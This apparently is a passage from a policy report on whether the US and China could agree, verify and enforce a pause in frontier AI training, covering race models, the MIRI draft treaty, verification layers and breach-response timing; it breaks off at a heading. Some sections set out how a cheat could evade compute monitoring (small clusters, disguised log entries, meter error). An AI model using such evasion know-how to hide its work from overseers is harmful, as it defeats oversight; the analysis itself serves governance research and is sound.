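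The difference between the two governments' estimates of the risk matters as much as how high the estimates are. If one government puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 50, both race. The first races whatever the other does. The second would have joined a pause, but against a racing rival it gets a payoff of 0.7 by racing and 0.3 by stopping. If the second government instead puts the risk at 80 per cent, it stops alone, and the less worried government gets the advantage without facing a competitor.

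Two governments that both put the risk at 50 per cent can also race if each believes the other puts it at 20 per cent, because each then expects the other to race. Agreement about the danger helps only if each government knows that the other agrees. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could persuade Beijing to start the race that Washington fears, much as Jervis's security dilemma predicts.

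Roussel and colleagues use a different model and find a similar split between a cautious and a reckless side. In their model, a state that races gains speed but, if it wins, has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A pause removes this risk. They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely, and they allow one side to be ahead.

Suppose two evenly matched rivals are in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about how ability turns into success. By the paper's formulas, a state should join a rival's pause if it thinks catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It should pause while the rival races only if it thinks catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Doubling the paper's measure of this technological uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners no longer makes victory as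 likely.

When the rivals are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races, because the leader will probably win anyway and the laggard sees its only chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues assume that a catastrophe would harm both states equally, and leave differing beliefs to future work. They read expert letters, opinion polls and official declarations since 2023 as signs that the perceived danger is growing. But a government gives up little by making a declaration, so declarations are weak signals in Kydd's terms.

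### What rivals know about each other's progress

These models descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which each team has a certain ability and chooses how careful to be, with more care slowing it down. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and a disaster is more likely the more precautions that team has skipped. Teams also differ in how much they mind a rival's success. *Racing to the Precipice* calls this enmity and finds that more of it always makes a disaster more likely.

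They found, surprisingly, that knowledge can add to the danger. In an example worked out from their formulas, two teams each regard the other's success as no better than a disaster. Their abilities range from 0 to 2, and dropping every precaution is worth 1 point of ability. If neither team knows its own ability, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own ability, the risk is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners. If each knows both abilities, the risk is 42 per cent, because teams with similar abilities cut corners to get ahead.

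Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. In their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and 98 per cent when it is 20.

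They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that revealing both sides' abilities makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but take more risks if they learn that they are level. Openness about abilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In one of their worked cases, secrecy becomes safer at a decisiveness of 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, and in 1961 learned it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik's launch in 1957 revealed a real but narrow Soviet lead in satellites, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its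 nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race.

The examples are suggestive but weak tests of the model, which concerns accidents caused by neglected precautions. The missile case is instead about the size of an arsenal. South Africa was never close to the superpowers in ability, although Emery-Xu and colleagues place it among the cases with a small gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that a laggard may leave a risky technology alone until it catches up, provided it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile.

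The models suggest that openness during a pause in AI training carries a risk that Coe and Vaynman's trade-off does not cover. An inspector who reveals that two countries are nearly level may make each more eager to sprint if the pause ends. A deal could reduce this risk by having inspectors report only whether a country is complying.

### Evidence that could settle it

Surveys of experts cannot yet show which game the rivals are in. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and that median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5 per cent. They used 15 per cent in their model. With Gan's inputs, all these figures give a prisoner's dilemma, but a government that put enough weight on survival could see an assurance game at 15 per cent.

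Experiments would be more persuasive than opinions. Katzke and Futerman claim that control methods may fail when capability jumps. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether methods that restrain one generation of models still work on a much stronger next generation. Scientists from both countries would have to run the tests or be able to repeat them, so that no error could persist in secret, as the American error about Soviet earthquakes did.

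Evidence on how long a lead lasts would help to settle the value of *Z*. Researchers could measure how soon followers match the leading models, and how much of that progress comes from copying or theft. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind owes 81 per cent of its initial progress to knowledge spreading from the leader, but he derives this share from assumptions rather than from measurements. How much a six-month lead matters would also depend on whether an army could use the new capability within weeks or needed years to build weapons around it.

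In one of Gan's simulations, a follower secretly advances throughout a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader's frozen models. The leader then restarts on schedule and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Such cheating would be decisive only if the follower could turn its temporary lead into a permanent advantage before losing it.

Findings on the two questions could make a pause more or less likely. Proof that leads are brief would weaken the case for racing, while proof that they last would confirm Daley's fear and give the leader a reason to refuse a pause. Proof that control is likely to fail would make both governments more willing to stop, but only if both believed it. If only the leader's scientists gave the warning, the laggard would have to consider whether the leader was trying to slow it down.

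## Whether a pause in AI training could be verified

Two governments might both fear a badly controlled AI and still refuse to pause, because neither could be sure that the other had stopped. How hard that is to check depends on what they agree to limit. A pause could cap the size of training runs, forbid research that makes training more efficient, or restrict what existing models may do. Each limit needs different evidence, and collecting it exposes different secrets. Satellite pictures can show that a large data centre exists, but to find out what its chips are doing, a monitor needs much closer access to things that companies and armies want to hide.

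### What a large training run leaves behind

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called *weights*, until it performs well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Compute* means the chips and running time that supply those operations. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a big building, a heavy power supply, cooling and fast connections between them. Nvidia's H100 chip, often used as a yardstick, can perform 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

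Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A monitor could therefore begin with factory and sales records. These records help less with chips that changed hands years ago, and China is building its own supply chain.

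A large project also needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at the leading AI companies at about 5,000. They also cite the head of an Amazon laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to build a leading model, so the group that matters most may be far smaller.

Research on algorithms leaves much less evidence. A better training method may fit into a few pages of code, and a researcher can test it on a handful of chips and remember it after changing jobs.

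### The MIRI agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that believes superintelligence built under present conditions would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, is the most detailed proposal for a pause. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. The draft sorts training runs by size:

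- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.
- For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data for review in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the run may use only methods from an agreed list.
- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal.
- *Post-training*, meaning further training of a finished model, is illegal above 10²³ FLOP. This limit covers models built before the treaty.

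The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP was set low because nobody can predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the leading ones in 2025, took about three times that much compute, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ceiling by the middle of that year.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility and register it. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the threshold at 16. Scher and colleagues describe all these numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

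If one country suspected a hidden site in another, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year, the figure the United States once wanted for the nuclear test ban. But every inspection would need the consent of an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no such veto, although none of them has yet demanded a challenge inspection.

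### How much a hidden cluster could do

How long a cluster takes to train a model depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are, and what share of their top speed they reach in practice. If the share is 40 per cent, the time needed for 10²⁴ FLOP, in seconds, is

10²⁴ / (number of chips × 0.4 × 990 × 10¹²).

The right-hand column gives Scher and colleagues' rough judgement of how easily a determined search would find a cluster of each size.

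| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| **16** | 5 years | Difficult |
| **100** | 10 months | Difficult |
| **1,000** | 1 month | Unclear |
| **10,000** | 3 days | Probably easy |
| **100,000** | 7 hours | Easy |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need only two years to reach the main limit. They assume that the chips run at 50 per cent of top speed and use less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast. On either estimate, few people would bother to break that limit with a cluster small enough to escape registration. The post-training limit is much weaker. The same 16 chips could reach its 10²³ FLOP in six months, or in about ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions, so someone could use an unregistered cluster to illegally modify an existing model.

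Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are the most troublesome because they could train an illegal model in one to ten months, would cost roughly $3 million to $30 million at 2025 prices, and might be missed by an intelligence agency. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier study, from 2024, adds that monitoring large data centres closely gives a cheat a reason to spread the work over many small ones. The treaty counts chips at different sites as one cluster if they work together, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites are connected in this way.

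The harm from such a breach depends on what the cheat would gain. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the level they consider dangerous, to leave a margin. A run a hundred times larger would take 1,000 chips eight years and 10,000 chips almost ten months, so a government that wanted such a model soon would need a cluster that others would probably notice. The designers of the Siachen sensors tolerated small breaches for the same reason. For AI, the argument holds only while the ceiling stays below the dangerous level, which better algorithms would lower every year.

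### Verifying limits on research

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. A model that now takes 16 chips five years to train would by then take them about three weeks. To keep the training time at five years, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to five after one year and below two after two years, and inspectors would then have to register ordinary office equipment.

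Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The draft treaty therefore also bans research into better general-purpose training methods, into training spread across unmonitored sites, and into more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

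This is the hardest part of the agreement to verify. In a later paper of his own, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) discusses a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations took fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total, to develop. Eight H100s could do that much computation in less than four days, and neither the register of clusters nor the monitoring of training runs would detect it.

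Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, however, and some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at a large scale. A secret group could find promising methods on a few chips but would need a big cluster to learn which ones work at scale. If inspectors watch all the big clusters, they can check the training code there for undeclared methods. Scher considers this one of the most useful checks, although it cannot catch a group that also has its own large cluster.

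He lists 28 measures. Eight are meant to detect covert projects, twelve apply to companies that have declared themselves, five apply to declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some are available now. The American securities regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body could do the same and offer asylum to whistleblowers' families. Other measures would do little against a determined state. A company's staff can sign statements that no banned research is under way, but a state running a secret project would have them sign anyway. Scientists have not shown that lie detectors work reliably.

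Making the research illegal would also reduce it. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of the present level, though he calls this speculative. If 30,000 people now do such work, the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 would continue. That is more than the 150 whom the head of the Amazon laboratory had in mind, but most would be scattered and working in secret, without large clusters.

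The greatest uncertainty is how much research AI systems will do themselves. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not obviously advance the field much on their own, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but very few people who could reveal it. Inspectors would also have to monitor how companies use finished models, which takes fewer chips than training and involves far more customers. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason, and is still unsure how well governments could verify limits on research.

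### Six layers of verification

Governments already ask AI developers to report on themselves. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, says such reports do not replace outside checks. The fullest survey of outside checks is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, based partly on interviews with 18 experts. It divides the task into four parts. A monitor must confirm that developers produced their declared models the way they say, confirm that these models have the claimed properties, account for everything that known data centres do, and make sure that there are no hidden ones.

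They then describe six layers of evidence, largely independent of one another.

| Layer | What it could show | What it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features inside chips** | What each chip did, with the smallest margin of error | Code, data and weights, if the protection fails | Serious unsolved security problems. Some existing chips may need replacing. |
| **Taps on the network between chips** | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The contents of a training run, if the analysis is not confidential | Engineers could add them to existing chips. The strongest versions need new hardware. |
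| **Power meters and other sensors, with repeat runs** | Whether declared jobs are genuine and add up to the total | The scale and pace of work, and the code and data of repeated jobs | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved. |
| **Whistleblowers** | Any breach that an insider knows about | Whatever the insider passes on | Ready, but effectiveness is unclear |
| **Interviews with staff** | Gaps and contradictions in their accounts | Methods and unrelated projects | Ready, but some people lie well |
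| **National intelligence** | Any breach, including hidden sites | Anything an agency can collect | In use, but outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

The third layer is an example of how the technical methods work. A data centre's operator logs every job its chips perform. A monitor reruns a random sample of the logged jobs on a small cluster that both sides have secured against tampering. Power meters provide an estimate of the data centre's total work, and the logged jobs have to add up to that estimate.

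Repeating a small share of the logged jobs can be enough to detect an illegal training run. Suppose an operator disguises the run as 300 innocent entries in a long log. A monitor who repeats 1 per cent of all entries has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. This exposes the run only if the false entry fails the test. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to detect code and data made to pass a partial repeat.

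The meters also need to be precise. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 2 per cent error would leave the work of 2,000 chips unaccounted for. Those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks, so the error could hide an entire violation of the MIRI agreement.

Whether staff expose a secret training project depends on how many of them know about it and how loyal they are. If each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure within the year. For a project with 20 people, the chance would be 18 per cent. A state would choose people less likely to report the project, and automation would reduce the number it needed.

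Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident of each other's compliance, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research on them has made substantial progress. They also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times MIRI's ceiling. Their conclusion therefore doesn't cover clusters of a few hundred chips.

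Other researchers reach similar conclusions about large data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but still finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It finds that these vary in maturity, and that any arrangement acceptable to both countries would need further research and testing.

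### What inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off also applies to AI. An inspector in an AI company could learn at least four kinds of secret, and exposing each kind would do a different harm.

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. Training methods would help a rival build its next model, and the rival would still know them if the agreement collapsed. Customer data belong to people and businesses that did not sign the treaty. A rival that saw military and intelligence work done on the same chips would learn what the host's armed forces rely on, and possibly how to disrupt it.

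A large AI data centre may serve shoppers, scientists and intelligence agencies in the same week. Nuclear inspectors rarely face this mixture of uses, because an enrichment plant does little besides enrich uranium. A large data centre is as conspicuous from outside as a missile silo, so a closed deal, which relies on outside observation, would be enough for counting the largest ones. Checking what the chips do would require an open deal, which gives inspectors access to facilities that hold many unrelated secrets.

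Daley points out that even bare reports on chip use, collected over time, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with hiring notices and satellite pictures, such data might reveal how fast a country could expand its AI work in a crisis. A rival could also keep the data and reanalyse them later with better AI systems.

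Daley's remedy, which he calls *filterability*, extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control to the whole agreement. The monitoring equipment should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the equipment collects, keeps and passes on. An automated code reviewer could in principle report that a program contains a banned method without showing the program to a foreign inspector. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrowly defined tasks, but nobody has shown that a complete system would withstand a hostile state.

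The MIRI agreement would only partly protect sensitive information. Inspectors would review code and data on the premises and could not take any away, and military sites could use automated checks instead of foreign visitors. But the treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both the American and the Chinese government. A neutral agency that reported only whether each side was complying would expose much less. Scher and colleagues chose to share the information with both governments because each would insist on reaching its own verdict, and they acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

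Negotiators could also choose limits that inspectors can check without learning much. The draft treaty requires any chips that the technical body cannot adequately monitor to stay switched off, and an inspector can confirm that a machine is off without seeing code, customers or weights. Another option is to limit the speed of the cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs far more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so chips joined by slow cables can serve customers but can hardly train anything large. Both limits protect the owner's privacy but reduce the value of its chips.

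Surveillance of people may also be a greater obstacle to trust than the technical checks. The treaty would have governments track where AI researchers work and question them about their projects. Scher warns that a government could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

### Auditors now or better tools later

People who want to wait for better tools argue that neither the United States nor China will accept monitoring that reveals its companies' secrets. Tools that protect those secrets are not yet reliable against a state, which could extract the keys that identify a chip or disguise banned training as permitted work. They conclude that governments need years of research before they can sign an agreement.

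Choussat and Khoja (2026) reject this argument in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. They propose *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The auditors could walk through offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so letting auditors see the work would mostly mean sharing existing logs.

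Placing auditors beside the engineers would probably work well inside a declared company. An illegal training run involves many people, a large share of the company's chips and weeks of records. Hiding all that from the auditors would be much harder than fooling a power meter. Auditors could also apply rules that no sensor could check, such as a ban on letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised.

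The proposal is weaker on secrecy. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can steal AI secrets anyway, through bribed employees, hacked networks or tampered hardware. If a rival already has most of what its auditors would see, inspection does little extra damage. But their examples show only that theft is possible, not how much each country has stolen. Spies get fragments and may be caught, whereas auditors would see the whole research programme as it develops and could ask the engineers to explain it. The country with the better methods would also give away more than it received.

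They compare their auditors to the American and Soviet inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors did not read weapon designers' mail, and the INF Treaty let them monitor missile factories only from the gate. Whole-lab inspection would give auditors access more like what inspectors had in Iraq, where the CIA used the visits for spying, except that both sides would have to accept the inspections voluntarily.

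Auditors inside known companies would also learn little about unknown ones. Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips companies have declared, then using satellite images and electricity data to look for any missing chips. As an illustration, if the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and the records accounted for 99.9 per cent of them, 10,000 would still be missing. Those could reach MIRI's ceiling in three days. Scher and colleagues doubt that owners would volunteer all their chips, and propose that police and intelligence agencies search for the rest.

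Much of this dispute arises because each side imagines a different kind of deal. Choussat and Khoja want a slowdown that lets companies keep training models for medicine or safety while holding back more dangerous abilities. Inspectors would have to read the code and the data to enforce such fine distinctions. They would need less access to enforce a plain ban on large training runs, because they could count chips, examine cables and confirm that machines are off. The slowdown would therefore restrict AI companies less than a ban but require them to reveal more, which may surprise a government that expects a milder deal to be easier to sign.

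Waiting for better tools also carries a risk, because verification may be harder by the time they arrive than their designers expected. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a covert attack by a state, and they saw no significant progress in the year after the estimate was published. In the meantime, companies would build more chips and train more capable models. Once models can do dangerous research by themselves, inspectors have to monitor their everyday use as well as new training, which is more intrusive.

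Governments could start with the verification measures that reveal least. MIRI thinks in-person inspections with chip counts and cameras could begin almost immediately. Engineers could add sensors and network taps once these had passed serious tests. Whether this gradual start would satisfy a suspicious government is partly a political question, because someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Daley warns of a loop in which fear of spying restricts access, restricted access leaves doubts, and opponents of the deal use those doubts to demand more access.

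### Tests that could settle it

Some of the necessary work has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which taps the network and reruns declared jobs. It also reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running racks of H100 servers as a test site, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a company's account of its own field and it gives no results, but a test designed by hostile experts is the right kind of evidence. Success on a few racks would still be weak evidence that the methods work in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

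A trial search for hidden clusters would address the most serious doubt. One government agency could set up clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips inside its own country, and a second could search for them using only the sources it would have against a foreign rival. The share found and the time taken would replace the guesses in the table above. The trial would need many clusters of each size, because even if the searchers found all of 20, the chance of missing one could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Clusters are also easier to find at home than in a country whose government is helping to hide them.

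Other trials could test both whether monitoring equipment detects violations and whether it protects secrets. One team would try to pass off a banned training run as permitted work. A second would receive everything the equipment had recorded and try to reconstruct the developer's methods or identify its customers. If both teams failed, governments would have much less reason to choose between effective auditing and privacy. If only one team failed, negotiators would at least know which weakness they had to accept.

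Limits on research need a separate trial. A company could let a few employees pursue a harmless but forbidden line of research for several months, with AI systems doing most of the work, while auditors and automated code reviewers tried to detect it. If they missed it, that would suggest that a pause has to rely on controlling chips, and that its limits will restrict AI development less as methods improve. If they found it, the result would be encouraging, but it would apply only to companies that have declared themselves.

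Both countries would have to take part in developing verification methods, as with tests of control methods. The scientists who developed monitoring for a complete nuclear test ban spent two decades on joint experiments, and Daley thinks AI needs a much faster version, with short rounds that experts can revise. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures now. Each side would learn something about the other's detection methods from joint trials, so the trials would need the same care over secrets as the agreement they were meant to support.

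## Whether a breach of an AI pause could be answered in time

After detecting an illegal training run, a government still has to decide what the evidence means, choose a response and carry it out before the violator gains a lasting advantage. When American officials assessed in 1989 how well they could verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons then under negotiation, they distinguished between collecting information, judging how much cheating would matter and having countermeasures ready in time. The Krasnoyarsk radar left the United States years to respond. In a preprint, Gan has calculated how much time a pause in AI training might leave, using assumed rather than measured inputs.

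### The price of deterrence

In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. They settle how closely to monitor each other and pay for it in advance. Each then secretly decides whether to comply. If one cheats, the other may find out within the response window and restart its own development. The payoff formulas and inputs already described for an AI race give C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6 for both sides.

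Let *w* be the response window in months and *m* the monthly detection rate. When *m* is 0.05, a continuing breach has roughly a 5 per cent chance of being detected each month.

1. A breach stays hidden for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*), and the cheat then gets T.
2. If the breach comes to light in time, the victim restarts and the cheat gets R.
3. Cheating does not pay if e^(−*mw*)T + (1 − e^(−*mw*))R is no more than C. Rearranging gives *m* ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/*w*. With these payoffs, the logarithm is 0.383.
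4. Monitoring costs each side 27 per unit of *m*. A side signs only if what remains of C after paying is at least R, so *m* can be at most (C − R)/27, or 0.0556.
5. The two limits meet when *w* is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring strong enough to deter a breach costs more than the deal is worth.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so a detection rate of about 3 per cent a month is enough to deter a breach. Over the whole window, that rate gives only a 32 per cent chance of catching a breach in time, but a cheat would lose 1.5 if caught and gain 0.7 by succeeding.

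A government that attempted a breach anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A rival unsure of the other side's payoffs would therefore still have reason to worry, since a leader who valued control more highly than in the model would make the attempt. Reducing the chance of success to 10 per cent would require a detection rate of 19 per cent a month and cost each side 5.2, when the whole gain from the deal is 1.5. Even if both sides spent that entire gain on monitoring, just over half of breaches would succeed.

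### A window that shrinks

In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. That knowledge spreads more slowly as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, which in the model doubles research capacity every year. A follower that breaches the pause later therefore has more chips and closes the same gap sooner.

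| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detection rate needed (per month) | Payoff left after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 4.5% | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 6.7% | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so the deal is worth less than racing after month 18.9, even though the follower's declared models are still exactly as far behind as on the first day. Inspectors who need ten months to find a breach would catch one in time if it began at the start of the pause, but would be more than a month too late if it began a year in.

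If monitoring cost half as much, a deal would stay workable until month 31.8. After that, the pause is due to end before a government that cheated could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, no deal would work even at the start. At the original cost, a deal stops being workable at month 14.8 if a government takes one month to restart after finding a breach, and at month 10.9 if it takes two. Two months would be fast by the standards of arms control. The United States left the INF Treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia of breaking it.

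### Rivals that are nearly level

A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. No deal is then possible at the original monitoring cost, though a deal could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much. If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so a deal can work only if a short lead does not decide the outcome. A deal never works if a six-month lead is decisive, but it lasts until month 12.4 if a lead must reach twelve months to be decisive.

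The gap the follower has to close, 12 months or only a few, therefore depends heavily on how it makes progress. A country that mostly copies slows down when there is nothing new to copy, while one that relies on its own research keeps going. The 12-month figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and nobody has measured it.

Unequal stakes would also weaken the deal. If the leader expected 60 per cent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from the pause and more reason to cheat, and the deal would fail at month 2.9.

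The agreement could last longer if it required both countries to do the same safety research. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a compliant 36-month pause by about a third. Applied to the 10 per cent risk assumed in the game, the same cut raises C to 2.6, so each side has more to lose by cheating and can accept more monitoring. The deal then works with a window of 5.44 months and lasts until month 25.5. The gain disappears if inspecting the safety research raises the unit cost of monitoring from 27 to more than about 34.

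### Assumptions that could change the answer

The monitoring cost covers resources such as staff and equipment but leaves out secrets lost to inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Under the model's formulas, the deal fails on the first day if the unit cost exceeds 47, and losing secrets worth three-quarters as much as the other costs would be enough to prevent the deal. Leaked training methods would also shorten the window by helping the follower catch up.

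The estimate of how long a breach would take also assumes that compute grows as if there were no agreement. If the two sides stopped adding chips, a breach in the second year would take as long as one on the first day, unless better algorithms shortened it. A freeze on chips is therefore worth far more in this model than its direct effect on training would suggest, but it would be expensive for companies that use chips to serve customers.

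The game also treats catching up as decisive, although the leader still finishes first in the simulation already described. The leader would have much longer to respond than the table implies, unless the follower could use its temporary lead within months, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

Both governments may still cheat after signing, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A government that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. At the minimum detection rate, a government certain that its rival will comply gains equally from complying and cheating, so the slightest doubt makes cheating the better choice. With more monitoring, a government can have some doubt about its rival and still do better by complying. At the highest detection rate both sides would pay for at the start, a government would comply if it thought its rival at least 36 per cent likely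 to do so, but monitoring at that rate would use up the whole gain from the deal.

Finally, Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. Real inspectors would sometimes mistake a permitted job for a forbidden one, or have evidence from spies that they could not make public. A government would end the pause by accident if it restarted training after every suspicion, but it would run out of time to respond if it waited for proof.

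### Which responses are credible

Restarting is the simplest answer to a breach, and in the basic example it is credible because R (1.0) is greater than S (0.6). But it also brings back the dangerous race that the pause was meant to prevent. Under the higher risks of Gan's main scenario, a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, and the victim of a breach does better to keep waiting. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the deal then works only until month 10.4. If the risk is 28 per cent, restarting is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that the deal fails almost immediately. The threat to restart therefore supports a pause only when governments think a race is dangerous enough to avoid but would still resume it after a breach.

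Restarting is a restorative measure in Iklé's terms, because it only returns the cheat to the old race. Sanctions could be punitive. If they lowered the payoff of a cheat caught in time by a further 1.0, the deal in the model would need a window of only 4.4 months and could last until about month 30. That is a large improvement in the model, but sanctions usually take longer than a few months to hurt, and a government that expects a decisive lead may think it can ignore them. The United States and China can also each veto UN Security Council measures. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the main penalty for a great power would be damage to its reputation. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which he considers uncertain.

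Chip controls work better before a breach than after it, when cutting off sales would do little because the violator already has the chips it is using. The Center for AI Safety recommends export controls, stronger enforcement and technology that verifies where chips are. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the spread of knowledge from the leader adds 2.9 months. Protecting the leader's methods may therefore delay the follower more than restricting its chips.

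Sabotage is a faster response to a breach. The 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of AI can expect its rivals to disable the project by covert cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. The paper argues that AI powers already face this threat because such projects are easy to sabotage.

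A cyberattack is a more credible response to a breach than an air strike. Even if it only delayed the cheat's project by two months, that would make up for a two-month delay in restarting the victim's own training. An air strike on a nuclear power's territory could start a war, and the victim would have to believe that losing the AI race was worse. Both kinds of attack also require a known target, so they would work better against a government that breaks the pause openly in a large data centre than against one that trains in secret at an undiscovered site.

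### Plan A

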